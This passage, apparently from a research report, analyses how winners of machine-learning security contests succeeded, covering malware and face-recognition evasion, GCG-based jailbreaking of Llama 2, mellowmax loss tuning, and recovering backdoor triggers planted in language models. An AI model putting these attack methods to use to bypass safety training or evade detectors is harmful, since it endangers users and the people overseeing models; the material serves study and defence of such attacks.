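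Using the model's response as the next candidate trigger is the step that could most reasonably be called a new method. Fixed-point iteration is a textbook technique, as momentum was in 2017, but Neural Cleanse has no equivalent because an image classifier outputs a label, which cannot be used as a trigger. The entrants in eighth and ninth place also reused the model's response this way, but their errors were almost twice AmbrosM's, so the idea alone does not explain the winner's lead.

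Last, AmbrosM set a channel to zero if all its values were below 0.005. Every top submission did something similar, and Kotowski and colleagues call it a key step in getting below an error of 0.10. Suppose a trigger affects only one of the three channels and has a range of 0.05. If a reconstruction leaves values of 0.004 throughout the other two channels, those values add (2/3) × (0.004/0.05) = 0.053 to the error, more than the winner's average error for a whole trigger.

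One of the private models contained no trigger, and the metric gave the maximum error to almost any non-zero value submitted for it. A team that submitted non-zero values in all three channels for that model added 1/30, or 0.033, to its final score, about a quarter of the gap between the file of zeros and the winner.

The winning entry combines existing techniques with one component that may be new. Nobody has published scores with the steps removed one at a time, so how much each step contributed to the gain is unknown.

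The winner used 13 hours of computing time, but ESA Sports came close with about one. That team evolved 100 random candidates and improved the best of them with gradient descent. It then smoothed the results with the same filter as the organisers' baseline. The filter made the result worse on trigger 19, a random pattern that switches rapidly. The organisers had included this trigger to test whether methods could find patterns beyond those a person might guess, and AmbrosM recovered it accurately.

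### The delayed baseline code

The organisers delayed their baseline code by a month to avoid biasing early entries towards their own approach. In the 2025 announcement, they had planned to hold it back until the last month. The best submissions arrived in the final days, but most of the improvement in scores came in the first month, before anyone else had the code.

Entrants didn't need the baseline code to make fast progress. It is harder to say whether the delay helped them, because early progress is normal on Kaggle. Tausczik and Wang (2017), in *To Share, or Not to Share?*, studied 25 contests from 2015 and 2016. In the median contest, the top score improved by only 0.3% in the second half. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2020) describes a chemistry contest on Kaggle in which the leading entry became about 12 times more accurate in the first week.

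The organisers also withheld less than it seems, because their June 2025 announcement names Neural Cleanse and gives the baseline's full loss function. An entrant who read it could have written a version of the baseline without waiting for the code, but would have had to find suitable settings.

If the delay was meant to produce a variety of methods, it didn't work very well. All seven documented methods from the top 14 optimise a candidate trigger, usually with criteria similar to the baseline's. The organisers had expected some teams to do something quite different, such as comparing the weights of the clean and poisoned models. They don't know whether no team tried this or the teams that tried it didn't reach the top.

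The published loss function may have led entrants to the same approach, but the task itself could have done so too. Once entrants know that the model copies its trigger, the obvious approach is to look for an input that the model copies. To separate the two explanations, the organisers would have to run a similar contest with the code available from the start, and another with no description of the baseline.

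### What other contests suggest about sharing

Every team could see the popular notebook, so there is no comparison group. Without the notebook, the 16 teams that copied it might have scored close to the file of zeros, or some of them might have found a better method. The 58% share describes how good the notebook was, not how much it improved anyone's result.

The closest thing to a comparison group comes from a field experiment on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. Boudreau and Lakhani, as summarised by Tausczik and Wang, compared a contest where nobody could share code with one where all submitted code became public immediately. Fewer people took part in the open contest, but its average and best solutions were both better. Participants learned from each other, and the most successful ideas spread.

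This supports sharing, but participants in the open version could not keep their code secret. On Kaggle, entrants choose what to publish, and the leaders tend to publish less. Tausczik and Wang found that 10% of participants shared code. In the second half of a contest, about 8% of those between the 80th and 90th percentiles shared code, compared with about 4% of the top 0.5%.

In *Building Community Knowledge In Online Competitions*, Cheng and Zachry (2020) interviewed 14 Kaggle participants about why they share. According to the summary of their findings in *Eliciting Best Practices for Collaboration with Computational Notebooks* (2022), experts tend to share only partial, high-level solutions during a contest to avoid revealing their strategy. The trojan notebook fits this pattern fairly well because, although it was a complete solution, its author was not among the leaders.

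Voluntary sharing may therefore help mid-ranked entrants more than top-ranked ones. Tausczik and Wang found that participants who shared code improved their own results, but found no improvement in the crowd's overall performance. They studied only 25 contests, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Does Exposure to Shared Solutions Lead to Better Outcomes?* (Hou, Chen and Gu, 2021) examined a larger sample of 237 Kaggle contests with cash prizes to see how teams' first submissions changed as more notebooks became available within the same contest. A 10% increase in the number of notebooks was associated with an improvement of about 0.01 standard deviations. The effect was about one and a half times as large at the bottom of the performance range as near the top.

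In 91 of the contests, the best score rose with both the number of teams and the number of notebooks, but additional teams helped less when there were more notebooks. Hou and colleagues estimate that the benefit of more teams is greatest with no notebooks, falls by more than half with 38, and disappears at around 550. They suggest that shared solutions discourage strong teams from exploring on their own.

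These figures are rough, and applying them to a trojan contest is speculative. Both the best score and the number of notebooks can only rise as a contest goes on, so part of the relationship may reflect the passage of time. Hou and colleagues also could not observe who reused which notebook, so in their analysis of individual teams they counted a team's votes for notebooks as a stand-in for reuse.

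*TraceML* (2026) examined the version histories of 4,465 Kaggle notebooks. In 23.7% of them, at least one version contained code nearly identical to another notebook's. In a subset of 430, only 3.3% were near-duplicates from beginning to end. Many of these matches may come from starter templates, but outright copying seems much rarer than borrowing some code and then changing it. In the trojan contest, the 16 teams that copied the notebook's solution were about 7% of all teams.

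What entrants share also differs from contest to contest. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) describes a contest to predict buildings' energy use in which participants shared 415 notebooks, especially in the early phases. They saw sharing as a way to put teams on an equal footing in mundane tasks such as finding erroneous data. In the chemistry contest, the best public notebook improved along with the leading entry but stayed well behind, with an error more than four times as large. The trojan notebook's error was only 2.2 times the winner's, so a team that copied it came unusually close to the top.

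## Winners' accounts of malware, face-recognition and hacking contests

Kaggle keeps its public notebooks, so researchers can count how often entrants share code. For contests that security companies run on their own websites, most of the evidence about reuse comes from what winners and organisers write afterwards. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) is unusually well documented because a team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil entered three years in a row and published its methods each time.

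### The 2020 malware contest

In the first MLSEC, in 2019, entrants received 50 working malware files and three models that detected all of them. They had to alter the files so that the models classified them as harmless, without changing what the malware did. Each file earned one point for each model it got past, for a maximum of 150. The Paraná team scored all 150 but came second because another entrant reached that score first. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Shallow Security* that they began with public tools. One of these worked against all three models, but its output exceeded the contest's size limit, so they wrote a smaller program to do the same job.

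The 2020 contest, organised by Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI, also had a defence track. Two of the three target models came from this track and were black boxes to the attackers. The organisers supplied the third, and everyone had a copy of it. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), about 60 people registered and five got a working file past at least one model. To check that a file still worked, the organisers ran it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records a program's behaviour, and compared its behaviour with the original file's. Ties went to the entrant who made the fewest queries to the models.

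The Paraná team won with 150 points. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) gives results for each stage of the team's attack, and the running totals below come from those results. The models detected every original file, so submitting the files unchanged would have scored zero.

| Stage | Points | Share of the winning score |
|---|---|---|
| A 2019 method, reused as it stood | 44 | 29% |
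| The team's 2019 program, with a small change for one file | at least 50 | at least 33% |
| The program adapted to fool the team's own defence model | 121 | 81% |
| A further disguise for the third, unknown model | 150 | 100% |

The second-placed team scored 47, so anyone who reused the approach the Paraná team published in 2019 against the organisers' model alone could have finished around second. Apparently nobody did, either because the other entrants hadn't read the paper or because they couldn't make the approach work on new files.

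The largest jump came when the team adapted its program to a model it had built itself. An outsider with the same papers and code would have lacked its knowledge of that model. The team also had its own sandbox, so it could test files without using up queries. SECRET (2020), as the team calls itself, described the attack in a blog post as "basically a straightforward application" of its earlier knowledge and infrastructure. Judging by the table, the entry recombined known techniques and adapted them to each target. CUJO AI notes that the first- and second-placed entries both used steps that the organisers had recommended to everyone.

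Ryan Reeves took the lead in the contest's final hours with fewer queries, and the organisers concluded that he had won. After he sent in his solution, as the rules required of winners, they discovered that for the last five days their system had accepted every file as valid, even files that crashed. They had introduced the fault while fixing a smaller one, and might not have noticed it without his write-up. With the invalid files removed, Reeves was no longer first.

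CUJO AI also tested ten of the winning files against commercial antivirus products. The average detection rate was 79% for the original files, 62% for the winning files, and 53% when the organiser repackaged the originals with an everyday desktop program. CUJO AI warns that such comparisons have limits, but this one suggests that a more effective attack than the contest's best was available outside the contest.

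### The 2021 contest and the 0.2% figure

More than 120 people registered for MLSEC in 2021, and entrants supplied all six target models. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that across almost 90,000 malware submissions, attackers evaded the top defences less than 0.2% of the time. Nobody got a full score in the malware track. The defences seem to have improved greatly since 2020, when one team beat every model.

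The low average is much less reassuring alongside the provisional results that SECRET (2021) published, because it mostly reflects the failures of entrants who made huge numbers of attempts. The results list 86,860 queries, 55,701 (64%) of them from a single entrant, who came third with 114 points. The Paraná team won again with 196 points from 600 queries, so about one query in three succeeded.

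The calculation may also be misleading. SECRET counted 162 evasions of the best defence, and 162 divided by 86,860 is 0.19%, so the organisers seem to have divided the evasions of one model by the queries to all six. If each query went to one model, the best defence received only about 14,500 of them, and attackers evaded it about 1.1% of the time. This is an inference from results that were not final, but the numbers fit closely.

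The Paraná team also built the best defence, which classified almost everything as malware. It passed the organisers' check for false alarms, which used a limited set of harmless files, but it flagged most of the ordinary programs that the team later gave it from other sources. Few organisations could use such a detector, and the team remarked that the contest had rewarded overfitting.

Attackers again relied heavily on earlier work. A new rule banned the type of program that had won in 2020, so the Paraná team modified its program to comply but kept a very similar strategy. For files this didn't handle, the team used well-known methods from previous years. CUJO AI also found many themes from earlier contests in the entries. The organisers gave a bonus prize for a competitive attack that entrants could automate with Counterfit, a tool for testing AI systems. Validation was still a problem,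 and the organisers had to check some files by hand.

SECRET concluded that established malware techniques remained effective and efficient despite progress in attacks based purely on machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a similar observation by Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Decades of ordinary malware practice may therefore be more relevant prior art for these contests than the adversarial machine learning literature.

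A smaller track that year shows why similar methods are weak evidence of copying. Nine participants altered ten fake phishing pages to get past seven models, and a program checked that each page still looked identical in a browser. Four participants scored the maximum of 70 points. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) reports that the published solutions shared their main ideas with one the organisers had developed internally, which the entrants had never seen. The organisers had needed about 5,000 queries, compared with 320 for the winner, and considered the top solutions more elegant than their own.

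### Face recognition in 2022

In 2022 the organisers dropped the malware track and added one on face recognition. Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, supplied photographs of ten celebrities. Entrants had to alter each photograph so that a black-box model recognised it as each of the other nine people in turn, for a total of 90 attacks. The system returned two numbers between 0 and 1 for each submitted image: the model's confidence that it showed the target person, and "stealthiness", a measure of similarity to the original photograph.

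*Face Pasting Attack* by Bunzel and Graner (2022), who came third, explains that an attack succeeded if the target had the highest confidence of the ten people and stealthiness was at least 0.5. Only total confidence counted towards the ranking. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 891,640 requests to the face-recognition system, with no limit per entrant. The results below are from Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), and both totals are out of 90.

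| Rank and entrant | Confidence | Stealthiness | What the entry reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alexander Meinke | 89.999912 | 54.27 | Face pasting, then Square Attack, a published black-box method |
| 2. Zhe Zhao's team | 89.999494 | 48.72 | Iterated gradient attacks on several surrogate models |
| 3. Bunzel and Graner | 89.998329 | 57.69 | Face pasting, tuned with a standard optimiser |
| 4. Jérôme Rony | 89.984533 | 61.05 | Techniques from several of his research papers |
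| 6. Ryan Reeves | 89.029803 | 52.79 | SimSwap, an existing face-swapping algorithm |

Meinke began by blending part of the target's face into the original photograph, then spent several hours improving the result by 0.0005%. He also made more requests than any other contestant. Bunzel and Graner pasted in the target's face and used an optimiser to adjust its position, size, angle and transparency. Both entries put some of the target's face in the image the model checks, which takes little knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

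Adversa AI singled out Rony's strategy as the most advanced. His was the only entry that did not combine two photographs. He built the attack on a surrogate model and, at every step, averaged over many crops of the image so that the attack would work however the target system cropped the face. It needed only a few hundred requests. The leading scores were so close to the maximum that the ranking depended more on persistence than on the quality of the idea, and Rony finished fourth, 0.015 points behind the winner on a scale of 90.

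Rony's stealthiness score, the highest in Adversa AI's results, is not strong evidence for his method either. Bunzel and Graner report that they could have gained about 20 points of stealthiness by giving up about 0.03 in confidence. That would have put their simple pasting at roughly 78, above Rony's 61. They suspect that the measure covered only the area around the original face, because images clearly different from the original could score near 1.

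They also tried a standard transfer attack, built on one public face-recognition model, and it failed completely, with a mean confidence of 0.0037 from the target model. Zhao's team used attacks from the same family and came second after adding several optimisations and more surrogate models. Adversa AI's remark about Rony implies that Zhao's team also combined photographs, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

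### Public tools and public documentation

The AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran a much larger contest on Kaggle in 2022. It drew over 3,000 competitors to 22 challenges, and solving each one revealed a hidden code, or flag. NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition*, written by a co-organiser, describes competitors using public tools and often reimplementing attacks from academic papers.

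In one challenge, competitors had to recover training images from a classifier they could only query. Some changed pixels at random, some guessed that the training data came from a well-known public dataset, and others used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source attack library. All three approaches could produce the flag, so we can't tell from a competitor's success whether public attack code was necessary.

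Nobody solved the Crop2 challenge during the contest. Competitors had to reconstruct an image that the organisers had used to corrupt a model, from over 800 billion possibilities. After the contest, the organisers hinted that the colours probably came from the default settings of a common plotting library. This cut the search to hundreds of thousands of possibilities, and a competitor solved the challenge within hours. Competitors had lacked a good guess about how the organisers made the puzzle, similar to the guess about trigger shapes that helped the winner of the Trojan Horse Hunt.

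Public material can also help by describing the target. In the Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge, entrants had to work out which public language model each of 12 anonymous models derived from. Developers had trained the anonymous models further, and entrants could see only the text these models produced. Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2023) report in *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* that 13 teams submitted answers over five weeks. The best team identified seven models correctly, and three others identified six each.

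The top three teams worked entirely by hand. They read the public documentation of the original models to find out which languages, subjects and years the training data covered, then wrote prompts to look for the same characteristics in the anonymous models. The fourth-placed entry, described in *Artificial Interrogation for Attributing Language Models* (2022), was automated. It compared outputs using measures from machine translation and a standard way of representing text as vectors.

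The organisers' automated baseline also identified six models, but it generated about 500,000 pieces of text, while the winning team made 1,212 queries. The baseline also used a text-generation setting unavailable to entrants, so the comparison can't show that manual work is better in general. Documentation written for ordinary users was enough to win this contest, but Merkhofer and colleagues expect the manual methods to struggle with a larger set of possible originals.

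### The limits of winners' accounts

Only five of those 13 attribution teams described their methods. These included the top four, and only teams that published were eligible for prizes. Several teams made very few queries, including one that got three models right with 12 queries, but none of them explained how they did it. Accounts from outside the top places are also rare in the other contests, including MLSEC 2022, for which Adversa AI (2022) announced that entrants had to publish their strategy to compete. One exception is *evasion phishing ai*, by an entrant in the phishing track who was not among its named winners.

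We can't judge a tool's value from its popularity among winners unless we also know how many losers used it. If nine in ten winners and nine in ten losers used a public attack library, the library had no visible effect on who won. It might still have raised everyone's scores, but there is no comparison group to test this, as with the popular notebook in the Trojan Horse Hunt.

Winners also choose what to disclose. The Paraná team's account stresses reuse, which supports its argument that simple and familiar techniques defeat machine learning detectors. A researcher describing their own published methods has the opposite incentive. Some winners disclose almost nothing. TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge* announces first place in both tracks of a separate 2019 contest but doesn't mention what the team reused. Even NVIDIA's selection of favourite notebooks from the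 AI Village contest begins with one by an NVIDIA employee.

Organisers who sell security services have a more direct interest. Before the 2022 contest, CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete* (2022) quoted Adversa AI as saying that it had never seen a face-recognition system without vulnerabilities and that this was "terrifying". Afterwards, Adversa AI concluded that adversarial attacks had the best overall results, advised companies to hire experts and invited readers to book a demonstration of its product. Its own table only weakly supports the conclusion about adversarial attacks, since face pasting took third place without any adversarial method and was the starting point for the first-place entry. CUJO AI's account of the 2020 contest is more credible because it includes an embarrassing mistake by the organisers.

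The same reasoning applies to entrants. The most informative results in these accounts are the failures, such as the 44 points that the Paraná team's old method scored and Bunzel and Graner's unsuccessful transfer attack. Both show how well a known attack worked against a new target before anyone adapted it, and neither made the entrants who reported it look better.

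## Automated attacks in the language-model trojan contests

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, several leading entrants started from the same program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and two of them recorded what their changes to it achieved. Winners' accounts rarely separate what a public tool did from what its user added in this way.

### How GCG works

GCG searches for an input that makes a language model produce a chosen output. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GCG replaces input tokens one at a time to reduce this loss:

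L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the input, the t's are the tokens of the chosen output, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token in turn. The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to produce the whole output.

An image attack can follow the gradient in small steps, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, and repeats three steps:

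1. It uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change for every possible substitution, and keeps the k most promising tokens for each position.
2. It picks a random batch from this shortlist and runs the model on each candidate to find the true loss.
3. It makes the substitution with the lowest loss.

If the input has 16 adjustable tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are 512,000 possible single substitutions. With k = 256, the shortlist contains 4,096 of them, and a batch of 512 means running the model on only 0.1% of the total.

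GCG is close to an engineering refinement of the 2020 method AutoPrompt, which chose one position in advance at each round, whereas GCG considers every position. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a seemingly minor change that greatly improved performance.

By the strict definition, GCG wasn't prior art for the 2023 contest. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) gives the opening time as 7 a.m. UTC on 26 July, and the GCG code repository dates from about 17 hours later. The delay hardly mattered to entrants, who had more than three months to use the method. The organisers knew it well, since two of GCG's four inventors co-wrote the contest's paper, according to the starter kit's citation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

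### The 2023 contest

NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* had a detection track and a red-teaming track, each with a smaller and a larger model. It promised to give entrants established baselines for both tracks as a starting point.

For detection, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an open language model. Ten triggers made the model produce each of 100 target strings. Entrants received all the targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the planting. For each of the other 80 targets, they had to submit 20 guesses at the triggers.

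For red teaming, entrants attacked the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse unsafe requests. They had to write a program that found 50 varied prompts for each of 50 forbidden behaviours. Automatic classifiers checked whether the model had shown the behaviour, but the organisers used those results only to pick the top ten teams. Manual scores then set the final order of the ten (Mazeika, 2023, *TDC 2023 Update*).

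It made sense to check responses by hand, because a model could agree to a task and still not do it. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report that their team, Confirm Labs, often got Llama 2 to begin an answer by agreeing, but it then refused a few words later. They also found that in one of the organisers' sample responses, the model had complied but carried out the wrong task.

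Confirm Labs came first in detection on the smaller model, second in detection on the larger model, and fourth in red teaming on the smaller model. All three entries used GCG, and the team reports that other leading detection teams used similar approaches with similar success. Its red-teaming entry is weak evidence of the methods used by the three teams that placed above it.

### Gains from modifying GCG

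The detection score was the average of two measures. The first, which the organisers called the reverse-engineered attack success rate, is an elicitation score: it measures how closely the model's output matches the target when given a submitted trigger. The second, recall, measures how closely the guesses match the triggers the organisers planted. For each target,

recall = (1 / |Y|) · Σ_y max_x BLEU(x, y)

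Y is the set of planted triggers, x ranges over the entrant's guesses, and BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Each planted trigger is compared with the guess most similar to it.

The table uses the results Maloyan and colleagues report for the smaller model. The first row is an estimate that assumes random sentences elicit almost nothing.

| Entry | Recall | Elicitation | Average | Share of the gain |
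|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | near 0 | 0.070 | 0% |
| Best of the three baselines | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.086 | 3% |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.089 | 4% |
| ARCA, public code | 0.077 | 0.358 | 0.218 | 29% |
| GCG, as the winning team modified it | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.577 | 100% |

ARCA is an automated method for auditing language models, and its code had been public since October 2022. It did much better than unmodified GCG, probably in part because the organisers had trained the models to resist standard optimisers, including GCG. Settings also matter, since another entrant got a much better result from GCG after light changes.

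Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* records the score after each change. The entry finished ninth of 26 on the smaller model and seventh of 16 on the larger one.

| Stage | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| An original search that built triggers token by token | below 2 |
| Public GCG code, adapted to the task | about 20 |
| Searches started from known triggers for other targets | about 30 |
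| More runs per target, each stopped once it succeeded | about 41 |
| Newly found triggers reused as starting points | 56 |

The original idea did worse than random sentences would have, at about 7. The adapted public code achieved about a quarter of the winner's gain over random sentences, and nearly all the rest came from choosing better starting points and running the search more often. These engineering refinements brought Suri within two points of the winning score of 57.7.

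Confirm Labs also found that a search for one target went much faster if it started from a trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes succeeding in one to three rounds. The team kept pools of successful triggers and added to them as it went. Straznickas and colleagues were surprised that this worked and suspect that planting the trojans somehow linked them inside the model. Two teams noticed the effect separately, so similar entries aren't evidence of copying here either.

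*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) also shows how much the starting point can matter. Its Checkpoint-GCG attack uses an unchanged search procedure, but its starting points are selected using details of how developers fine-tuned the defended model. It succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 6% from the usual starting point. Outside attackers would rarely know those details, just as they would rarely have 200 of the planted triggers.

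The Confirm Labs team also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. Detection entries could run for at most 48 hours on one high-end processor. If those averages hold for the detection models, the 1,600 required guesses would take 53 hours without the tuning and less than eight with it, so tuning alone made a complete entry possible.

The team's most original change was to the loss. GCG's usual loss adds up the negative log probabilities of all the target tokens, but a single wrong token is enough to change the rest of the model's answer. If one input gives four target tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives all four 0.6, the first has the lower total loss, 1.93 compared with 2.04. But the contest had the model pick the most probable token at each step, so the first input probably fails at the last token, while the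 second is certain to work.

Confirm Labs replaced the sum with a formula called mellowmax, from a 2016 paper on reinforcement learning:

mm(ℓ) = (1/ω) · log((1/n) · Σ exp(ω·ℓᵢ))

Each ℓᵢ is the loss on one of the n output tokens. A larger ω gives more weight to the token with the highest loss. With ω = 1, the first input scores 0.73 and the second 0.51, so the search now selects the one that works.

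The team reported a test on the 80 targets, with four starting points each, in a reply below *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* on the forum LessWrong. Mellowmax succeeded within 50 rounds in more than one run in five, compared with fewer than one in eight for the usual loss. The team cautioned that the organisers had trained the models to resist GCG with its usual loss, so any unusual loss might have helped. Like momentum in 2017, mellowmax came from another field, so its use here could count as either a modest new method or a recombination.

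In red teaming, the team combined GCG with manual jailbreak techniques from a published paper, which greatly reduced the number of rounds needed. The team also changed where the adjustable text sat relative to the request. That cut the average search from 154 seconds to 64, within the contest's computing limit of about 69 seconds per prompt. An attempt to steer the model's internal activations instead of its output worked less well, because the measurements were noisy and slow to compute.

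### High elicitation and low recall

Confirm Labs elicited every target on its own machines, but its leaderboard scores were 97% and 98% because a few triggers failed when the organisers ran them with a different batch size. Maloyan and colleagues write that most participants got close to 100%, and that even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could reach that level. But according to Straznickas and colleagues, nobody's recall exceeded 17%, and random guesses got 14% to 16%.

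Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts the winner's recall at about 0.17, compared with about 0.14 for random sentences. With that baseline, recall accounts for less than 3% of the winner's gain in score over random sentences. A team that elicited every target but learned nothing about the planted triggers would have scored 57, almost the same as the winner.

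The two measures differed because many different inputs can produce the same output. The organisers planted ten triggers for each target, but the model also responded to other, unintended strings. GCG searches for any input with a low loss, and the planted triggers did not have the lowest loss. When Confirm Labs started GCG from a planted trigger in the smaller test model, the search stayed there only about 33% of the time. In the other cases it moved to a nearby string with a lower loss.

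The team tried several changes to the loss to favour planted triggers, but none succeeded. Suri kept searching after finding working triggers and submitted those that produced the target most reliably. This raised recall from about 13 to 16, the level of random guessing. Public GCG and all three baselines had lower recall than random sentences, probably because optimised strings look less like the organisers' triggers than ordinary sentences do.

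Entrants refined GCG, which finds an input that causes a given output. That is what an attacker needs, but the detection task was to identify the triggers someone had planted. This requires evidence about the training process, which a faster search for working inputs doesn't provide. Because the score averaged recall and elicitation, better elicitation could hide the lack of progress on recall.

The task may have been impossible, so low recall doesn't prove that entrants lacked ingenuity. Theoretical work has shown that trojans can be undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, though so far only in toy models. Straznickas and colleagues don't claim that recovery was impossible in this contest, and they suggest studying the models' internal workings. In the Trojan Horse Hunt, by contrast, the models' forecasts offered a direct clue to the triggers.

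### Stronger baselines in the 2022 contest

The 2022 challenge used image classifiers. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70 teams submitted entries and that the winners beat the baselines by a wide margin in every track. The baselines included Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which learns to tell trojaned models from clean ones by their responses to chosen inputs.

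Most of the tracks used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one, expressed here as a percentage. Random guessing scores 50. The trivial score for labels assumes random guessing, and the trivial score for hidden trojans comes from standard trojans, made with no attempt to hide them.

| Task | Trivial score | Best baseline | Winner | Baseline's share of the gain |
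|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojaned models (AUROC) | 50 | 73.7 | 99.98 | 47% |
| Name the label the trojan forces (% correct) | about 6 | 55.7 | 98.6 | 54% |
| Locate the trigger (% overlap) | 0 | 6.6 | 28.4 | 23% |
| Hide trojans from three detectors (highest AUROC, lower is better) | 94.1 | 73.9 | 49.3 | 45% |
| Final round: detect better-hidden trojans (AUROC) | 50 | 60.3 | 100 | 21% |

Exness, which won the first track, calculated simple summary statistics for the weights in each layer of a model and trained an ordinary statistical model on them. Another team, IUB, applied a time-series classifier directly to the weights and got a perfect score in the final round. Mazeika and colleagues call both approaches innovative. Few earlier detectors had used the weights directly as input, since a model contains far more numbers than a typical image.

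Other entries combined published methods. PurdueRutgers merged two detectors, K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, and came second in locating triggers, 0.3 points behind the winner. That task had the most room for improvement, which fits with how hard it was to recover triggers in 2023.

The scoring for the trojan-hiding task was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing a detector's AUROC below 50. Such a detector is still useful, since reversing its answers turns an AUROC of 20 into one of 80. Mazeika and colleagues say the winning entries still beat the baseline after allowing for this.

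For the final round, the organisers hid trojans with a method from one of the leading entries. Two of the three baseline detectors did no better than guessing, yet two teams detected the trojans perfectly. Evading known detectors was therefore poor evidence that a trojan would evade a detector designed later.

The organisers also gave entrants 250 labelled training models for each of the four image tasks, half of them trojaned, according to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024). An auditor with one suspicious model would rarely have so many comparable models. The winning approach could not have worked without these examples, but they don't alone explain the winner's 99.98, because MNTD had the same examples and scored only 63.4 in the first track.

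### Comparing the supplied models in the 2024 contest

A 2024 contest asked entrants to find universal backdoors, which are triggers that switch off a model's refusals whatever the request. Rando, Croce and colleagues made five versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, each with a different planted trigger (*Competition Report*, 2024). Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each version. A separate model rated how safe the responses were, and the score was the sum of the average ratings for the five versions, so lower was better.

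Any string that worked would count, so the problem suited GCG. The organisers knew of no method for this exact task and supplied no baseline attack. They received 12 valid entries.

| Entry | Score | Share of the winner's gain | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 12.0 | 0% | none |
| Cod (3rd) | −20.4 | 71% | Genetic algorithm, with GCG as one step |
| Krystof Mitka (2nd) | −29.7 | 92% | Comparing the five models |
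| TML (1st) | −33.4 | 100% | Comparing the five models, and gradients |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 | 110% | none |

The top two teams noticed that all five models came from the same original model. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The tokens in each model's planted trigger appeared unusually often in that model's training data, so their embeddings should have changed more than those of other tokens.

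TML measured the distance between each token's embeddings in every pair of models:

dᵢ(r, s) = ‖vᵢ(r) − vᵢ(s)‖₂

Here vᵢ(r) is the embedding of token i in model r. The embedding of a token from model r's trigger should differ from that token's embedding in all four other models, while a token from model s's trigger should stand out only in comparisons with s. For each model, TML took the 1,000 tokens with the largest distance in each of the four comparisons and kept those that appeared in all four lists.

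For four of the models, this reduced the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. The number of possible five-token strings fell from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion, so TML could use a simple random search. Mitka averaged the distances instead, and for one model he guessed missing words that would complete an English phrase. He recovered one planted trigger exactly and all but the last character of another.

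Most of the advantage came from the fifth model, where Mitka and TML had average ratings of −7.3 and −6.7 and no other team got below −1.3. That model accounts for 83% of Mitka's lead over Cod and 54% of TML's. On the other four models combined, Cod's GCG-based entry was only 1.6 points behind Mitka.

TML used another method on two models that often refused in the same words. It used gradients to make that refusal less likely, following the approach behind GCG. On one of these models, its string worked better than the planted trigger and shared no token with it. Rando and colleagues say this was the only submission to beat a planted trigger, but in their results a team called A_struggling_day also did so on the same model.

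The top teams in 2024 found triggers close to the planted ones, although the score didn't require it. Nobody managed this in 2023, when the score did require it. Entrants in 2023 could compare models too, since they had the weights from before and after the planting. However, the 2023 organisers had used further training to try to hide traces of the planting, and Straznickas and colleagues say this stopped them from working out what had changed. The 2024 organisers had planted their triggers in 25% of the training data to make them strong, even though earlier work had found 5% to be enough.

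### Whether exploiting a contest's construction is ingenious

Rando and colleagues warn that a real auditor is unlikely to have several copies of a model, each poisoned differently. One could therefore argue that the top two teams solved the organisers' task without showing how to find backdoors. A milder version of this criticism applies to the winner of the Trojan Horse Hunt, who guessed that people had drawn the triggers by hand.

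Under the four grades, the idea is best classed as a new method for the task rather than a trick. The rules allowed it, every team had the same five models, and there was no earlier method to copy. It also depended on the correct insight that poisoned training leaves marks on the embeddings of the trigger's tokens.

The method's practical value depends on what else an auditor would have. Many companies build on public models, so an auditor could often compare a suspicious model with its original. That comparison would be less clear than the contest's, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes embeddings, and contestants could use four other models to help filter out those changes. Nobody in the contest tested how well the method works with only the original model.

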